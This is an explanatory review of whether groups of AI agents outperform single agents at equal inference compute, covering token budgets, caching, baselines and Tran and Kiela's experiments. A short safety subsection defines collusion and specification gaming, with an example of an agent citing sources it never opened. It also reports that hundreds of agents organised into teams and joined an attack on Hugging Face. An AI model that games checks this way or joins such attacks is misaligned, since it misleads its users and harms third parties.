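# Groups of AI agents and single agents compared at equal inference compute: performance and safety

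## Single agents, groups of agents and the compute they use

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over several steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A single-agent system is one agent doing a task alone. In a multi-agent system, or group, several agents work on different parts of a task, or check and combine one another's results. Groups have done well in many published tests, but they typically use much more computation than a single agent, which makes their results hard to interpret.

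Suppose a company wants a report on the market for electric cargo bikes. Five agents write a better report than one agent, but they use ten times as many tokens, the small pieces of text in which language models read and write. Teamwork may account for the whole improvement, since five agents can look in five places and catch each other's mistakes. But a single agent with ten times as many tokens could have searched for longer, rechecked its figures and perhaps written an equally good report, in which case teamwork accounts for none of the improvement. To find out how much teamwork contributed, an experimenter has to give the single agent and the group the same total number of tokens, called a matched budget, and compare the reports again.

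Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that much of the published evidence for groups is subject to this uncertainty, because the groups produced longer reasoning or more exchanges than the single agents they were compared with.

### Agents, contexts and tokens

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and produces some reasoning and an action, such as a search query. The search engine returns its results, the software around the model adds them to the text so far, and the model produces its next action from the longer text. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in three equations. Given the history hₜ up to step t, the agent selects the action aₜ = π(hₜ), where π is the decision rule that the language model supplies. The environment returns an observation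 oₜ = E(aₜ). The next history, hₜ₊₁, is hₜ with the pair (aₜ, oₜ) appended.

The context is the text a model can read when it produces its next output, and in a long task the history makes up most of it. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum length of its context. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens, according to International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*. When a history is too long for the window, the software has to cut or summarise it.

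Separate contexts also distinguish a group of agents from a single agent. An agent that rereads and criticises its own draft is still one agent under the definition Kim and colleagues adopt, because everything happens in one loop with one history. Two copies of the same model with separate histories are two agents, and each can access the other's findings only through a message or a shared file.

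Inference compute is the computation used to run trained models. Researchers mostly measure it in tokens. Some count only thinking tokens, which Tran and Kiela define as the tokens a model generates as intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. A token is an imperfect unit because its cost depends on the model, whether the model reads or writes it, and whether the provider has cached it, as the AI company Anthropic notes in *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*.

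### Five ways to arrange the work

Kim and colleagues compare five arrangements, and the cargo-bike report can illustrate all of them. The report must cover market size, competitors, their prices and the relevant regulation.

In the **single-agent** arrangement, one agent researches the four topics in turn and then writes. Whatever it learned about the competitors is still in its context when it researches their prices. But the work is slow, and the context fills up with search results.

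In the **independent** arrangement, four agents each take one topic and work at the same time without exchanging messages. A last step joins their texts. Kim and colleagues deliberately kept this step crude, with no comparison of the outputs and no vote, to show what parallel work achieves without correction. If the agent on market size counts only private buyers while the agent on competitors includes delivery firms, the report will contain that contradiction.

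A **centralized** group has a manager, usually called an orchestrator, that divides the task, hands the parts to workers, reads what they return and may ask a worker for more. The workers communicate only with the manager. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a short account of the same study, compares this arrangement to a hub with spokes. The manager can notice that two workers have defined the market differently, but it can also become a bottleneck, since every finding must pass through its context.

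A **decentralized** group has no manager. The four agents send their findings to each other over several rounds and try to agree on the report. The agent researching competitors might mention that one manufacturer has gone bankrupt, so the agent researching prices can leave out that manufacturer's catalogue.

The **hybrid** arrangement keeps the manager and also lets the workers exchange some messages directly.

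Kim and colleagues describe how the number of model calls grows in each case. In the table, n is the number of agents, k the number of steps each may take, r the number of rounds the manager runs, d the number of rounds of discussion and p the number of rounds of messages between workers. The last column gives illustrative counts for four agents with ten steps each, three rounds of management or discussion and two rounds of messages between workers. We calculated these counts as if the formulas were exact, which they are not.

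| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Model calls, roughly | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody | k | 10 |
| Independent | Nobody; one step joins the results | nk + 1 | 41 |
| Centralized | Manager and workers | rnk + r | 123 |
| Decentralized | All agents with each other | dnk + 1 | 121 |
| Hybrid | Manager and workers, and some workers with each other | rnk + r + p | 125 |

If every agent keeps its ten steps, the centralized group therefore makes about twelve times as many calls as the single agent. If both are limited to 40 calls in total, the single agent can take 40 steps, while each worker in the centralized group can take only about three per round.

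### Why a group uses more compute

The largest part of the extra compute comes from the agents' separate contexts. Every agent needs the instructions, the background and its own working history. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends the full conversation with every request, and each member of an agent team has its own conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation on costs, such a team uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when its members draw up plans before they change any code. This is a rule of thumb for customers, not an experimental result, but it compares a group with one agent at work, which many token figures do not.

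Each message uses compute when an agent writes it and again whenever another agent reads it. If five agents each send one message to all the others, the group writes five messages and reads them twenty times in total. Merging the results then takes more compute.

Agents also repeat each other's work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early version in which the lead agent gave instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One agent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Other early runs created 50 agents for a simple question.

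Kim and colleagues measured an overhead relative to the single agent of 58% for independent groups, 263% for decentralized ones, 285% for centralized ones and 515% for hybrids. These percentages don't measure token use. In one passage they describe the measure as a count of messages between agents, but a related formula uses the number of turns. Turns seem more likely, because a single agent sends no messages to other agents and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

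Splitting the work can also save tokens. An agent that runs a large set of tests itself keeps the output in its context from then on. If it leaves the tests to a second agent, it gets back only a summary, and Anthropic recommends this as a way to cut costs. The figures above suggest, though, that in practice coordination tends to use more tokens than splitting the work saves.

### Anthropic's research system of 2025

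Anthropic's June 2025 account of the system behind the research feature of its assistant, Claude, became a standard reference on this question. A lead agent plans the research, creates other agents that search in parallel, reads their results and decides whether to continue. When it is done, another agent adds the citations. In the terms used above, this is a centralized group.

On an internal test of research questions, a group of agents with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group found the answer by dividing up the companies, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed.

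Anthropic reported that its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. By these figures, a multi-agent system used a little under four times as many tokens as a single agent. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the figures are for typical use and people may well bring harder questions to multi-agent systems.

Anthropic also analyzed what drove scores on BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for hard-to-find information. The number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance by itself, and 95% when combined with the number of tool calls and the choice of model. The company concluded that groups work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem."

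The 80% describes how closely scores and token use moved together on BrowseComp, whereas the 90.2% gain comes from a different test. The two figures therefore don't show that tokens produced four-fifths of the gain and teamwork the rest. Separating the two effects would require the score of a single agent with the group's token budget, which Anthropic does not give. Under the system's own rules, using more agents also always means more searching. The rules prescribe one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, and 2 to 4 agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison.

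A single agent may be unable to make good use of fifteen chats' worth of tokens, because its context fills up or it gets stuck on one line of search. If so, the ability to use those tokens productively is part of what the group contributes. Anthropic makes a similar argument, saying that groups extend token use to tasks beyond the limits of one agent. Experiments are needed to test whether single agents run into that limit, and the answer may change as models get better at handling long contexts.

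A group can also be faster. Anthropic reports that running agents and tool calls in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. A comparison at equal compute does not measure this benefit, but a customer in a hurry might reasonably pay for it even if the answer is no better.

### Groups as ordinary products

By late 2026 the large AI companies were offering groups of agents as a feature that customers could switch on. OpenAI's API has a test version of a multi-agent mode for models including GPT-6.2 Astra. A root agent creates other agents, each with its own context, and combines their work. By default, up to three of them can be active at once, but there is no fixed limit on how many the root agent can create during a run. Google followed with a preview of /swarm on 10 November 2026, according to Mynavi News' *Google最上位AI「Gemini 4 Carbon」を一般提供* (2026). From a single prompt,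 /swarm sets up a team of named agents that divide a task and coordinate on a shared message board. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* also describes a verifier that checks their work.

OpenAI recommends one agent when each step depends directly on the one before. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* warns that teams use significantly more tokens and recommends a single session, or helpers that mostly just report back, for sequential work. This advice is sensible, but it does not tell customers how much of a better result is due to the team.

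At the largest scale, even the developers may not know how many agents a task needs. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days, working as a swarm, a large group with little or no fixed hierarchy. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent reasoning at OpenAI, had no evidence that so many were necessary. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because running thousands of agents is so expensive. Brown gave most of the credit to the underlying model.

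### Why safety needs the same care

Researchers also ask whether groups behave worse than single agents. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended, and each study has to state its standard for judging this. Collusion is cooperation between agents for their own benefit, against the interests of others or the rules of the setting, as when two agents that sell the same product agree to keep prices high. Specification gaming is meeting the literal test for success while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent asked for a market report with at least twenty sources might list twenty pages it never opened.

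A group of agents has more opportunities to break rules than a single agent because it does more. Suppose that each agent independently has a 1% chance of breaking a rule in a run. The chance that at least one of n agents breaks it is 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ, or about 5% for five agents and 63% for a hundred, even though each agent is no more likely to break it than a single agent would be. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves into teams and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. We can't tell from the number of participants alone whether communication made the agents more inclined to attack. Testing that would require comparing the group with a single agent, and also with the same number of agents that have the same total compute budget but cannot communicate.

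## How a compute budget is fixed and counted

To give a group and a single agent the same compute budget, an experimenter first has to decide what to count. Two systems can write the same number of tokens while one reads fifty times as many, costs twice as much or finishes in a fifth of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, recommends logging six quantities separately: thinking tokens, all tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts and the use of external tools. Before seeing any results, experimenters should also declare which of these they will match, so that they can't choose the one that favours their own system.

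### A discussion counted in tokens

Suppose five agents discuss a question for three rounds. The prompt is 2,000 tokens long, and each agent writes 1,000 tokens a round. From the second round on, every agent rereads the prompt and everything all five have written so far.

Suppose five agents discuss a 2,000-token prompt for three rounds, and each writes 1,000 tokens per round. The group writes 5 × 3 × 1,000 = 15,000 tokens. In the first round, each agent reads only the prompt, so the group reads 5 × 2,000 = 10,000 tokens. In the second, each agent reads the prompt and 5,000 tokens of discussion, so the group reads 5 × 7,000 = 35,000. In the third, the discussion has grown to 10,000 tokens, and the group reads 5 × 12,000 = 60,000. Reading and writing total 120,000 tokens.

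A single agent that reads the 2,000-token prompt once and then writes 15,000 tokens processes 17,000 tokens in total. If everything the agents write counts as reasoning, the group uses the same number of thinking tokens as the single agent but processes seven times as many tokens overall.

The sevenfold gap depends on the single agent writing without a break. An agent that uses tools rereads its whole history at every step. If it writes the same 15,000 tokens in fifteen steps of 1,000, it also reads 135,000 tokens, not counting what the tools return. That brings its total to 150,000 tokens, more than the group processes.

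Agents can read far more than they write. In the main experiment of *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a test of long-lived agents, the agents read about 2.2 billion tokens and wrote about 23 million. A budget that covered only the tokens they wrote would have left out about 99% of the total.

### What each unit leaves out

Tran and Kiela set their budget in thinking tokens, which limits how much reasoning each system may do. The budget doesn't count the tokens that agents read, which make a discussion expensive. That is reasonable in a study of whether splitting up a line of reasoning helps, but a customer still has to pay for the 105,000 tokens the group reads.

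Counting all tokens includes the reading, but it ignores the size of the model and the other differences in cost mentioned earlier.

Floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that the chips perform, do reflect the size of the model. A common approximation is one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × (tokens read + tokens written)

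Parameters are the numbers a model learned in training, and the active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models Tran and Kiela tested, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. With a model that has 70 billion active parameters, the group's discussion takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations and the single agent's run about 2.4 × 10¹⁵, the same sevenfold gap.

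The approximation fails for long contexts because it omits attention, the step in which the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. In a standard design, attention adds roughly 4 × L × d × n operations per token, where L is the number of layers, d the model's width and n the number of tokens in the context. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so at about 53,000 tokens of context, attention takes as many operations as everything else combined. In our example no context exceeds 17,000 tokens, so the error is moderate. In a comparison between one agent with a very long context and several agents with short ones, the approximation would understate the single agent's compute.

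The time a model takes can depend on how long the chips spend fetching its parameters from memory, as well as on the number of operations. A model reads many prompt tokens together with one fetch, but it writes one token at a time and needs a new fetch for each. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates the arithmetic time and the fetching time separately for reading and writing, and uses whichever is longer. Its figures are for a compressed Llama 3.1 70B that runs on eight Nvidia A100 chips and serves 16 requests at once. Reading a token takes about 0.014 milliseconds of machine time, and writing one takes about 0.18. At those rates, the group's discussion would take about 4.1 seconds and the single agent's run about 2.7, so the sevenfold gap in operations shrinks to about 1.5-fold in machine time. These are theoretical times,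 and real servers may be slower.

Counting a budget in money allows comparisons between systems that mix models. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose steps toward solving 100 number puzzles while a second model judged the steps. When GPT-4 was also the judge, the system solved 76% of the puzzles for $159.87. With the cheaper GPT-3.5 as the judge, it solved 72% for $33.53. Most of that saving would not appear in a token count. But prices also reflect discounts and profit margins, and a provider can change them without changing the computation.

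A group tends to finish sooner than a single agent that writes the same number of tokens. Five agents can write 3,000 tokens each at the same time, so their discussion takes about as long as writing 3,000 tokens, plus reading time, while the single agent has to write all 15,000 in sequence. A study that reports time therefore has to state whether it added up the duration of all calls or measured the wait from start to finish.

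### What caching changes

Most of the text the group reads is repeated. A model computes intermediate results for every token it reads, and the software can cache these results so the model doesn't have to process the same text again.

A cache can be reused only for an unbroken stretch from the beginning of the text. *EfficientAgent* (2026) explains that a change early in the history makes the cache useless for everything after it, even where the later text is identical. The five agents can in principle share one cache if they all start with exactly the same text, but if each starts with its own role description, it can reuse only what it has processed itself.

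The table applies both cases to the discussion. For the last row, we assume that a token written costs five units, a token read costs one unit, and a token read from the cache costs a tenth of a unit. Actual prices vary between providers.

| | Group, no cache | Group, one cache per agent | Group, shared cache | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read afresh | 105,000 | 60,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
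| Tokens read from a cache | 0 | 45,000 | 93,000 | 0 |
| Tokens written | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Read afresh or written | 120,000 | 75,000 | 27,000 | 17,000 |
| Cost in units | 180,000 | 139,500 | 96,300 | 77,000 |

With a shared cache, the group processes about 1.6 times as many new tokens as the single agent, instead of seven times as many, and costs 25% more. Caching helps a single agent with tools even more. It cuts the tokens processed by the agent that works in fifteen steps from 150,000 to 17,000, because nearly everything that agent rereads is its own earlier text.

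*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes a way to keep the cache valid when a task calls for several roles. One agent plays all the roles in a single conversation, and the software adds each role's instructions at the end of the history instead of the beginning. On programming tasks with the small open model Qwen-3 8B, this agent read an average of 3,269 tokens per task, compared with 2,302 for separate calls, but took 53.5 seconds rather than 55.0. The paper also reports savings for GPT-4o mini, but these are weaker evidence because they come from a simulation of ideal caching.

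A cache also takes up memory. By *EfficientAgent*'s formula, Llama 3.1 70B needs about a third of a megabyte per token at ordinary precision, or about 4 gigabytes for the 12,000 tokens that the agents read in the last round. When memory runs out, the software has to discard some of the cache. According to *Efficient Serving for Dynamic Agent Workflows with Prediction-based KV-Cache Management* (2026), a single cache miss can then force the model to reprocess tens of thousands of tokens. The compute a group uses may therefore depend on how busy the servers were, which is a good reason to log cached and uncached tokens separately, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends.

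### Choosing the single-agent baseline

A single agent can spend a large budget in several ways, and a group may beat one of them and lose to another.

The simplest single-agent baseline is one long run, in which the agent reasons until it has an answer or reaches the compute limit. Comparing a group with this baseline tests whether dividing the work helped. The baseline's weakness is that the agent may stop early and leave most of the budget unused.

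Repeated sampling with a vote, or self-consistency, uses up the budget more reliably. The model answers the same question many times from scratch, and the most common answer becomes the final one. These attempts never exchange messages, so a group has to beat the vote to show that exchanging messages improved the result, rather than the number of attempts alone.

How many attempts the vote should get depends on the unit. Fifteen samples of 1,000 tokens match our group's writing. But each sample also reads the prompt and so processes 3,000 tokens, which means that the group's 120,000 tokens would pay for 40 samples. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a general formula for discussions in which every agent rereads everything:

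k = KT + ½K²T(T − 1)r

Here k is the number of samples that use as much compute as the discussion, K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of one sample's tokens that the model writes. In the example, r is one third and k is 15 + 25 = 40. If the agents read only the others' messages from the previous round, k falls to about 28. In both cases, a vote among five or fifteen samples would use less compute than the discussion, so the comparison would favor the group.

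Majority voting requires answers that can be counted, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it can't be used on five market reports. Another call to the model could choose among the reports or merge them, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi would class even that as a group, because one call uses the output of others. Tran and Kiela likewise count a setup in which a model judges separate answers as a multi-agent system.

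In self-revision, the agent criticises its own answer and tries again. This is a weak baseline if the model can't recognise its mistakes, and beating it is then little evidence that a group is better than a single agent. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge its own solutions to school mathematics problems, it approved 99% of the correct ones but detected only 16% of the wrong ones.

A fourth option is a single agent that plays all the roles in one conversation. This keeps the group's division of labour but removes the separate contexts, so comparing it with the group can show whether the group gains from having several agents or only from a good plan.

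### An early comparison at equal budgets

Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 for comparing methods at equal budgets. They took 100 questions from each of five collections and allowed about 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting used 20 samples. Debate used 18 queries, with six agents each answering in three rounds. Reflexion, a self-revision method, used ten proposals and nine reflections on them.

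On four of the five collections, the vote usually beat the more elaborate methods. On HotpotQA, where each question requires combining several facts, it only matched debate and Reflexion, and a method that plans before it answers did better when combined with voting. On the number puzzles mentioned above, a method that explores many partial solutions and discards the weak ones beat the vote by a wide margin with GPT-4 but fell far behind it with GPT-3.5.

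The comparison with debate is especially informative because both methods use their first six queries to get six independent answers. The methods differ only once the debaters start reading each other's answers, and from then on debate gained less from additional queries than the vote did. The debaters' answers also became more alike. Debate did even worse when Wang and colleagues counted tokens instead of queries, because each later round adds more text to reread.

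With 100 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, so small differences in this study could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues recommended total tokens as the best single unit, partly because many providers charged the same for reading and writing. In their own price list, however, GPT-4 cost twice as much per token written as per token read.

### Budgets that agents do not spend

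Most studies cap the compute a system may use, but the system can use less than the cap. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was tested on FRAMES, a collection of questions that require several steps, a single agent and a group of copies that answered separately used similar amounts under a low cap but not under a high one. Under a cap of 500 thinking tokens, the single agent used 474 on average and the group used 500. Under a cap of 10,000, they used 1,307 and 5,571.

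Tran and Kiela also found that, for Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the number of thinking tokens Google's interface reports can differ widely from the length of the reasoning it displays. On MuSiQue questions that each require linking four facts, they allowed a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent 10,000 thinking tokens. The interface reported that the agent used 1,687, but the displayed reasoning came to only about 359. Raising the cap from 1,000 to 10,000 added almost nothing to the displayed text. For a group of agents working in sequence, the interface reported 1,681 tokens and displayed about 977. The group therefore used practically the same compute as the single agent by the reported count, but nearly three times as much by the displayed text.

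Tran and Kiela think the reported numbers are inflated. The displayed text could also be incomplete, since a provider may show a summary instead of the full reasoning. By either count, the single agent used less than a fifth of its budget.

Groups could exceed very low caps. With a cap of 100 tokens on FRAMES, the reported number of thinking tokens was 84 for a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent and 281 for the sequential group. The group's accuracy was 65%, against 37% for the single agent, but the two did not use equal compute. Google describes the setting as a guide, not a strict limit, and each model has its own permitted range. A group that makes several calls may exceed a small budget because each call uses a minimum number of tokens.

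To get the single agent to use more of its budget, Tran and Kiela tried a prompt that asks it to look for ambiguities, consider at least two interpretations and choose one before it answers. On MuSiQue with a 10,000-token cap, Flash's reported token count rose from 1,687 to 3,000, and its accuracy rose from 33.8% to 36.9%. On FRAMES, the prompt helped both Gemini models at the 100-token cap but made no difference or lowered accuracy at higher caps. The prompt also changes what the agent thinks about, so we can't attribute the improvement on MuSiQue to longer reasoning alone.

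### Rewording the questions

Equal budgets don't help much if a model has seen the test questions in training, because it can then recall an answer without reasoning. Tran and Kiela checked for this by rewording the MuSiQue questions in two ways. A simple program replaced stock phrases, such as "When was" with "At what time was". Separately, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each question completely while keeping its meaning.

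The light rewording lowered accuracy slightly in most cases. The largest drop was from 22.9% to 20.4%, for a sequential group of Qwen3 agents with a 2,000-token cap. The complete rewrite mostly raised accuracy, for example from 33.1% to 35.8% for a single Flash agent with a 1,000-token cap.

Tran and Kiela take this pattern as a sign of memorization, but a complete rewrite should have hurt a model most if it had memorized the questions. It may be more likely that Gemini made the questions clearer as it rewrote them. The test is more useful as a check on the comparison between the single agent and the sequential group. The single agent stayed ahead in every version, for both models and both caps.

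### Why a curve says more than one matched point

Even when a single agent and a group get equal compute, the result at one budget may not hold at another. With a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens on FRAMES, a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent scored 68% and a group of separate copies of the model with a judge scored 43%. With a cap of 10,000, the single agent scored 69% and the group 72%, a difference within the margin of error.

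A plot of accuracy against the tokens the systems reported using shows that the group needed almost four times as many tokens to catch up with the single agent. At the 10,000-token cap, the single agent used about 1,200 tokens and the group about 4,500. When the group used about 1,400, it scored only 56%.

A curve also shows where extra compute stops helping. More votes make the most common answer more certain to win, even when it is wrong. Wunderlich and colleagues found that voting levelled off at about ten samples while one multi-agent method kept improving, so the better method depended on the budget.

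Two systems are rarely measured at exactly the same budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for such cases. A claim that a group did better requires a comparison with a single agent that used at least as many resources. The claim can be rejected if a single agent did equally well with the same resources or fewer.

The voting curve also has to extend to the budget of the method it is compared with. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, a debate used 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 samples, but the voting curve stopped at 16 samples. Extending the curve by guesswork would have meant assuming that voting had nothing more to gain, so the experiment needed a set of 24 samples.

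## What is lost when one line of reasoning is split among agents

One theoretical reason to expect a single agent to beat a group with the same compute budget is that a message between agents is usually much shorter than the reasoning behind it. The receiver has to work out again whatever the sender leaves out, or do without it, while a single agent would still have it in its context. Tran and Kiela, of Stanford University, made this argument mathematically in April 2026 and tested it on questions that take several steps to answer.

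### The data processing argument

Suppose the task is to find the birth year of the engineer who designed a certain bridge. The documents mention two engineers called John Hale, a father born in 1820 and a son born in 1851, and one letter shows that the son drew the plans. A single agent that has read the documents can answer 1851. In a group, one agent reads the documents and reports only that John Hale designed the bridge. A second agent looks for his birth year, finds two men of that name and has to guess.

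Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the message. Then M = g(C), where g is the sender's way of summarising the context. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much knowing C reduces the uncertainty about Y. If the two birth years seem equally likely at first, the uncertainty is one bit. The full context removes all of it, so I(Y;C) is one bit. The message leaves both years equally likely, so I(Y;M) is zero.

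The data processing inequality is a standard theorem that covers all such cases:

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

To prove it, we can split the information that C and M jointly give about Y in two ways:

I(Y;C) + I(Y;M|C) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C|M)

The vertical bar means "given". Once the context C is known, a message M made from it adds nothing about the answer Y, so I(Y;M|C) is zero. This leaves I(Y;C) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C|M). The last term is the information about the answer that is in the context but missing from the message. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the message keeps everything in the context that is relevant to the answer.

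The best predictor that sees the context C also errs no more often than the best predictor that sees only the message M, because anyone who has C could write M and then answer as the receiver would. In the bridge example, the predictor that sees C never errs, while the one that sees only M errs half the time.

Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent uses information more efficiently than a group with the same number of thinking tokens, if the single agent makes full use of its context. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, describe a parallel theorem by Ao and colleagues, which shows that a network of agents that receives no new outside information can't outperform an ideal decision maker with all the information the network has.

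### Messages that drop the decisive fact

Agents can send each other accurate messages that are useless. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If each agent reports the probability that the order is correct, both rightly say 50% and neither learns anything. If they tell each other the types instead, they can determine whether the order is correct.

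In a test with more detailed orders, Chu and Shen's program combined such probability reports from two agents and got 44 of 60 cases right with each of three models. When the program instead forwarded the specifications themselves to a model, it got all 60 right. For another task, Chu and Shen calculated exactly how much information the reports would lose. With Qwen3.5-27B, the measured penalty was within 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits) of the calculated loss in nine settings.

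How much a message loses also depends on whether the sender knows what the receiver needs. In a third task, one agent had a manual and another had an error code to look up, and their messages were limited to 64 tokens. When the second agent named the code first, it got the right entry in all 100 cases. When a program without access to the code sent as many entries as would fit, the agent got the right entry in 74. But with a more compact encoding, a small manual fit entirely into one message, and asking first made no difference.

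An agent may misread even a complete message. Qwen3.5-27B received a manual's entire table of 1,024 entries in compact form and misread it in 3 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when allowed eight times as many thinking tokens. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise distinguishes the information a message contains from the information its receiver can use.

The tasks were artificial, and the systems did not have equal compute. Still, the last result is hard to reconcile with the data processing argument, because the extra thinking tokens improved the model's answers without giving it new information.

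### Why thinking helps at all

An agent computes its reasoning from the question, with some randomness. By the data processing inequality, the reasoning therefore can't contain more information about the answer than the question does. An ideal predictor would gain nothing from thinking tokens and would answer at once. Real models do benefit from thinking, which is why both the single agent and the group use thinking tokens, but the inequality doesn't account for this benefit.

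*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of information that depends on how much an observer can compute. Under this measure, computation can create usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds. A message containing the result of a long calculation can therefore give a model more usable information than the pages of figures from which the result was calculated.

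The inequality is also hard to apply to Tran and Kiela's own experiment. In their sequential group, every agent received the original question as well as the earlier agents' results. The published prompts contain no source documents, so the models seem to have answered from memory. Each agent therefore had both C and M, and an ideal predictor does exactly as well with both as with C alone. The later agents lacked the earlier agents' reasoning, which affects how well a real model answers but not how well an ideal predictor does.

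Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves more generally that when all agents start with the same information, communication can't add any. This doesn't mean a debate must do worse than a vote with the same number of tokens, because the outcome depends on how well real models use the computation. The proof also excludes outside feedback, such as search results or the output of a test program, which can add information.

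The argument also leaves out the benefit of independent attempts. An ideal predictor would gain nothing from a second try, since it would reach the same answer, but a model that gets a question right in 40% of its runs may well benefit from several tries if it or another model can recognise the best one.

Tran and Kiela also relax their assumption that a single agent uses its context well. An agent that uses its context badly effectively works with a damaged version, C*. More damage leaves C* with less information about the answer, which raises the lowest error the agent can achieve. The full context still has at least as much information about the answer as the messages agents send each other, but C* may have less. A group could then outperform the single agent if each agent in it reads a smaller piece well and passes on a good summary.

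### Four models and five kinds of group

Tran and Kiela compared the systems on FRAMES and on MuSiQue questions that link four facts. They used the open models Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The budgets ranged from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and both question sets.

| System | How it works | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
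|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Reasons step by step and answers | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential | A planner lists the steps, agents do them in turn, and a last call states the answer | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | A planner lists separate subtasks, agents do them at the same time, and a last call combines the results | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles | Agents with different roles work on the question, and a last call combines their answers | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
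| Debate | Agents answer, critics correct the answers, and a judge picks one | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | Agents answer separately, and a judge picks one answer | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led every group by at least three points. At 10,000, three groups, each with several agents working on the whole question, were within a point of it. The two groups that divide the question into parts stayed behind, and the sequential group, the closest match to the theory, gained less than a point from the tenfold increase. Splitting one line of reasoning seems to hurt performance on these questions, while separate attempts at the whole question bring a benefit that is missing from the theory.

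The groups nearly tied with the single agent at 10,000 tokens, but they used more of their allowance, so the result is less favourable to them than it looks. With the two open models, debate used about 2.6 to 3.5 times as many thinking tokens as the single agent and still scored lower on average, 32% against 35%. With the Gemini models, debate scored almost two points higher, 52% against 50%, but used several times as many tokens by Google's count.

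At 100 tokens the pattern reverses, and four of the five groups outperform the single agent. Gemini groups often overran this cap, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek groups did not. On those two models, the sequential group and debate both averaged about 28%, against 26% for the single agent. The short results that agents pass on may not count as thinking tokens, which would matter most when the budget allows only a few sentences of reasoning.

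### Where debate won

Debate did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where it beat the single agent at every budget. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, debate scored 44.4% and the single agent scored 41.3%. Google's interface reported fewer thinking tokens for debate (661) than for the single agent (816), although debate's displayed reasoning was about twice as long. Whether debate won at equal compute depends on which measure is right.

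With a cap of 5,000 tokens, debate's lead grew to five points (47.0% against 41.9%), but debate used three times as many tokens by the reported count. Tran and Kiela also tested a prompt for longer thinking, which asks a single agent to weigh several interpretations of the question. It raised the single agent's score to 45.5%, closing most of the gap with about half of debate's tokens.

Tran and Kiela also compared the single agent with the sequential group across several Gemini versions without capping their thinking. Gemini 2 Flash scored about four points lower as a group, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.9% alone and 39.6% as a group, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% and 48.9%. They read this as evidence that better models don't give the sequential group an advantage. Without a cap, splitting the work also seems to lower the two Pro models' scores very little, though the group may have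 used more compute.

### Too little exploration or too much drift

Average accuracy doesn't show why a system failed, so Tran and Kiela examined the reasoning of the single agent and the sequential group on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, with a cap of 1,000 tokens.

| Who answered correctly | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 265 | 209 |
| Only the single agent | 124 | 96 |
| Only the sequential group | 72 | 60 |
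| Neither | 714 | 810 |

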